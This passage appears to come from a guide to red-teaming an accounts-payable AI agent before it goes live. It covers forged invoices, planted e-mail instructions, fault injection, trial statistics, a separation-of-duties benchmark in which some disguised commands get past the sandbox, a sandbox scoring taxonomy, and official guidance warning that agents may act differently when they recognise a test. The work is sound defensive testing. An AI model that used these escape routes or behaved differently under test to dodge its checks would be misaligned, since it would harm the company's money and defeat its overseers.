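The tester should also switch off the six layers in pairs, which makes 15 combinations. Suppose the policy engine and the payment system both refuse payments to accounts that aren't on file. With either one switched off, the other still blocks the payment, but with both off it goes through. Removing the log or the detector may not change whether an attack succeeds, so the tester should then measure how long the attack continues.

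The tester breaks parts of the system on purpose by disconnecting the log store, leaving an approval request unanswered, removing the labels from a record, and crashing the harness just after it sends a payment. Each time, the system should respond as the outage rules require. The tester must also confirm that each fault occurred. If the log store stayed connected, for example, the test wouldn't show how the system handles losing it.

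**Attackers should be able to adapt.** They should know the rules, see the reason for each refusal and have hundreds of attempts. The test report should give the number of different methods they used as well as the number of attempts.

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (ASD's ACSC, 2026), guidance from six government cyber security agencies, recommends sampling several responses to the same prompt to reveal more of an agent's behaviour. The agencies also warn that agents may behave differently when they recognise a test. The forged invoices should therefore look like the company's ordinary mail.

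**Tests should be repeated after every change.** The agencies describe a procurement agent whose company checked its permissions only at deployment. An attacker takes over a minor tool connected to the agent, inherits the agent's excessive rights, and approves payments without triggering an alert. A new tool therefore needs the same tests as a new model. Tests of the rules can run automatically after every change, while the slower exercise with human attackers can follow each new model, tool or major policy change. Some test attacks should stay hidden from the builders, who may otherwise fix only the cases they have seen.

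### What to measure

| Measure | How to count it | A common mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success | Attacks that caused a forbidden outcome, divided by attacks tried | Leaving out how many attempts each attacker had |
| Unauthorised side effects | Runs with any action nobody authorised, divided by all runs | Checking only the runs that failed or contained an attack |
| Benign tasks completed | Genuine invoices handled correctly, divided by all genuine invoices | Testing only when no attack is under way |
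| False blocks | Legitimate calls refused, divided by all legitimate calls | Ignoring that one task may make ten calls |
| Approvals per task | Requests sent to clerks, divided by tasks | Reporting the average but not the busiest day |
| Time to detect | From the first harmful action until a person reads the alert | Leaving undetected attacks out of the average |
| Time to stop | From the first harmful action until the last one takes effect | Forgetting payments already in the queue |

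These measures only make sense together. An agent that refuses every invoice has an attack success rate of zero.

Testers should count held actions separately, because an attack has neither succeeded nor failed while a payment is waiting for a clerk's approval. They should report how many actions the engine held and how many of those the clerks approved.

### How many trials are enough

A language model can give different answers to the same prompt. In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, Jing (2026) asked three models to judge each of 150 proposed actions five times. The models ran at temperature 0, a setting meant to reduce variation. All five answers agreed for only 48.7% to 71.3% of the actions, depending on the model.

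Even a perfect result leaves room for failures. Suppose 100 independent attacks all fail. If the true success rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^100. The highest rate that would still produce it at least 5% of the time is:

```text
(1 − p)^100 = 0.05
p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.030
```

If 100 trials produce no failures, the true failure rate is at most about 3%, with 95% confidence. This upper limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of trials, so showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a failure.

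The trials must be independent. Testing 20 forged invoices five times each gives 100 runs, but if the result depends almost entirely on the invoice, the company learns little more than it would from 20 trials, and the limit is about 14%. The limit also applies only to attacks like those in the test, and an attacker may find a more effective one.

The policy engine is deterministic, so it doesn't need repeated trials of the same case. Its tests should cover many different cases instead, including missing fields and two calls at once.

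### The separation-of-duties experiment

Jing's main experiment, published in September 2026, removes safeguards from a system that runs commands on a Windows computer. In this system, a planner proposes an action, and a policy gate allows it, denies it or asks for approval. An executor runs permitted actions, and an auditor reviews the log. Each approval covers the exact contents of one file and works only once.

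The benchmark has 313 cases: 54 normal tasks, 74 openly dangerous operations, 122 disguised attacks, 31 attempts to change a file after approval or misuse an approval, and 32 deliberate faults. It starts with a proposed action, so it doesn't measure how often an attacker could persuade an agent to propose one. Jing compared eight versions of the system. As a separate baseline, he asked three models to judge a sample of the cases and told them to require approval before anything dangerous.

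| Version | Disguised attacks permitted | Legitimate tasks not carried out | Where the result comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | 98.3% | 0% | Benchmark decisions |
| Check on the command's text | 43.6% | 0% | Benchmark decisions |
| All four roles, no sandbox | 30.8% | 0% | Benchmark decisions |
| All four roles and a sandbox | 7.7% | 11.1% | Behavioural model of the sandbox |
| Instructions only, Claude Opus 5 | 89.8% | 3.3% | Real model answers; no actions run |
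| Instructions only, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 94.9% | 0% | Real model answers; no actions run |
| Instructions only, GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 0% | Real model answers; no actions run |

These figures are calculated as if every request for approval were granted. That is a sensible worst case for an agent working alone, but it makes a model that asks first look as dangerous as one that acts without asking. A company whose clerks review requests carefully would get better results from both the models and the gate.

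The 7.7% figure covers only disguised attacks. The sandboxed version also had a "false allow" rate of 23.0%, which matches 17 of the 74 openly dangerous operations. Quoting only the lower figure makes the system look safer than it was.

The behavioural model is code that predicts what the sandbox would do. To check it, Jing ran 94 attack commands in the real sandbox, using a relocated copy of the system. Of the 66 that gave a usable test, five (7.6%) took effect.

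This close agreement with 7.7% is largely a coincidence. For the same 66 commands, the behavioural model predicted 3.0%. Across all 94, it predicted five successes, none of which was among the five that occurred. The model was built on the assumption that if the sandbox blocked writing a file, it would also block deleting one, but an agent could delete a file outside its workspace if the file was on another drive. That deletion was the only clear escape among the five successes. Three others deleted files inside the workspace, and leftover files made the fifth unclear.

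Jing also ran the commands with the real sandbox off. In 88 usable pairs of runs, 45 commands that the sandbox had refused now ran, and no command changed the other way. If the sandbox made no difference, changes in either direction would be equally likely, and the chance of all 45 going the same way would be 2 × 0.5^45, or about 6 in 100 trillion. This is the experiment's strongest evidence that the sandbox adds something the gate doesn't.

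The sandbox matters so much here partly because a command can be disguised in many ways. The accounts-payable agent, by contrast, sends the account, amount and order as separate fields, so its policy engine has less to parse.

**Effect on legitimate work.** The behavioural model originally blocked 11 of the 54 normal tasks. Jing found that it had mistaken five read-only actions for writes, which left six wrongful blocks, caused by the gate permitting some folders that the sandbox didn't. A builder can avoid this by using one list of permitted folders for both. Claude Opus 5 failed to carry out one of 30 normal tasks, but the numbers are too small to show a real difference between six in 54 and one in 30.

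The benchmark revealed four programming errors that design reviews had missed. One made the gate refuse every request of two kinds, so the system looked stricter when it was broken. Another let the agent reuse an approval. Checking that a file hadn't changed after approval raised the share of blocked attacks on the approval process from 61.3% to 90.3%. The check made no difference to disguised attacks, so testing only those would have made it look useless.

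The log kept every record when one program wrote at a time. It lost 9.66% of records when two programs wrote at once and 31.32% when eight did. A lock that forced the programs to take turns stopped the losses but made each write about 4.5 times slower.

The tests also went wrong. After a change to the code, one deliberate fault stopped taking effect, and the share of faults that the system appeared to handle safely fell from 87.5% to 81.2%. In the first attempt without the sandbox, two commands reached the live system through a network share and deleted a protected file. Jing restored the file, but the accident shows why a test copy must have no connection to real systems.

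### Scoring the sandbox

Before running tests like these, a builder can look for gaps in the design with *The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy*, which TechRadar dates to March 2026. It scores the strength of seven layers from 0 to 4. A 0 means no enforcement, and a 1 means that the program inside can get around the limit. A 2, which OpenAI's network boundary received, means a software limit that an operator can change. At 3, the operating system's kernel enforces the limit and nobody can loosen it during the session. A 4 means that the resource is absent from the sandbox or that hardware separates it from the program.

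The scoring guide, *Agent Sandbox Taxonomy (AST)*, gives typical scores for common mechanisms. Under its definitions, the accounts-payable design would score roughly as follows:

| Layer | Worker that opens attachments | Harness that runs the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Separation from the host | 4: microVM | 3: container with gVisor |
| Resource limits | 4: fixed when the microVM starts | 0: the configuration sets none |
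| Files | 4: its own file system | 3: depends on the container |
| Network | 4: none | 2: only through the proxy |
| Credentials | 4: none inside | 4: the proxy attaches them |
| Control of actions | Not covered | 2: policy engine |
| Logging | 1: start, finish and output | 3: hash-chained records |

The exercise shows that the harness has no limit on memory or processor time, so a flood of e-mails could bring down its machine. The worker also lacks action control, but this matters less because the worker has nothing valuable to act on.

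The scores are preliminary because they come from a written design. TechRadar reports that nearly all of the 26 product entries were based on documentation. The guide advises testing high scores on a running sandbox, and the project supplies a probe for testing one.

The taxonomy scores a combination of products by taking the highest score any of them gets at each layer. This helps a buyer find gaps, but it can't show a common-cause failure, such as one administrator password that can be used to disable all the products.

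High scores also don't rule out data theft. According to TechRadar, the taxonomy treats data theft as addressed when the file, network and credential layers all score at least 2. Cowork might well have met that standard when it uploaded users' files to an attacker's account through an approved site. The taxonomy doesn't score human approval, so the phone call that stops the forged Harlow invoice doesn't affect the result.

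### What official guidance asks for

CISA (2026), the US cyber security agency, announced the six-agency guidance on 1 May. Australia's ACSC led the work, joined by agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The agencies recommend many of the tests above, including attacks by specialists, deliberately introduced faults, and regular checks of whether an agent can bypass filters, monitors and human reviewers. They also recommend that agents have no write access to logs and that system designers decide which actions need human approval.

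The agencies' advice that organisations use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks is harder to apply. Read strictly, it rules out the accounts-payable agent, which handles money and confidential prices. A cautious company could start with an agent that only matches invoices to orders while clerks enter the payments. This fits the agencies' advice to expand an agent's access and autonomy in stages.

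The agencies also suggest having several agents approve moderately risky actions and adding a person for high-risk ones. For bank details, approval by several copies of one model would add little, since they share the same weaknesses. Jing quotes an industry analysis about the risk of agents getting around separation of duties by passing requests through one another.

According to the agencies, current testing methods can be sensitive to small changes in wording and only partly reproduce real conditions, which makes reliable validation "nearly impossible". Passing a test can therefore support a decision to run the agent, but it can't replace limits on what the agent may do.

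NIST, the US standards institute, has so far concentrated on identity. In February 2026, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a project on how organisations should identify agents and control their access. NIST (2026) asked for comments on those subjects, on auditing and on prompt injection, and received over 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). NIST is still inviting comments and hasn't settled the project's scope, according to the NCCoE project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, so builders can't yet test against a finished NIST standard.

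*Back to the Future*, written by NIST staff, recommends giving each agent its own identity, tied to the person or system operating it, and narrow credentials that expire soon. It also warns about approval fatigue. A tester can check the identities and credentials by trying an expired key and another agent's key.

OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, publishes a *Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, which the six agencies list as a resource. TechRadar's author considers the list a useful checklist of threats but says it can't produce a score for comparing sandboxes. Jing reports that a separate OWASP standard requires application code or a policy engine, never the model, to make access decisions. This requirement is easier to test because the tester can replace the model's output with a forbidden call and see whether the engine refuses it.

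### An acceptance checklist

The company should collect the following evidence before the accounts-payable agent goes live. The numerical limits are suggestions for this company.

| Requirement | Evidence | Accept if |
|---|---|---|
| The worker can't reach anything outside its microVM | Results of hostile scripts run inside it | Every attempt to open a connection or read other files fails |
| Payments go only to verified accounts | Prepared calls sent straight to the engine; the payment system's own list | No forbidden draft appears, even with missing fields, odd numbers or simultaneous calls |
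| A clerk phones before bank details change | Phone records matched to approvals; results of planted requests | Every approval has a matching call to the number on file |
| Each approval works once | Crash tests before and after the payment system confirms a draft | The payment system shows one draft per approval |
| Text from an e-mail can't gain authority | Notes and labels saved after a test with planted instructions | No note contains an exemption, and no untrusted account becomes "verified" without a clerk |
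| The log is complete and unchanged | Daily comparison with the engine and payment system; hashes kept elsewhere | Nothing is missing, even with several invoices in progress |
| Outages stop the right actions | A dated record of each deliberate fault, with proof that it occurred | The system follows the outage rules every time |
| Alerts reach somebody who can act | Times from planted incidents, including one at night | Someone pauses the agent within 30 minutes of a serious alert unless they can show it is false |
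| The emergency stop works | A timed drill with payments in the queue and a copied key | No new draft appears after the stop, and the copied key fails once administrators revoke it |
| Attackers who know the design fail | A report from outside testers, with methods, attempts and intervals | No forbidden outcome occurs in 300 independent attacks, which allows a true rate of up to about 1% |
| Genuine invoices get through | A replay of last quarter's invoices | The rules wrongly stop no more than six of 300 invoices a day, and clerks have time for every request |
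| The tests match the live system | Version numbers of the model, prompt, harness, tools and rules | Every number matches the version the testers used |

Finance and security should both sign the checklist. When a version changes, the company should repeat the affected tests before it lets the new version draft payments.
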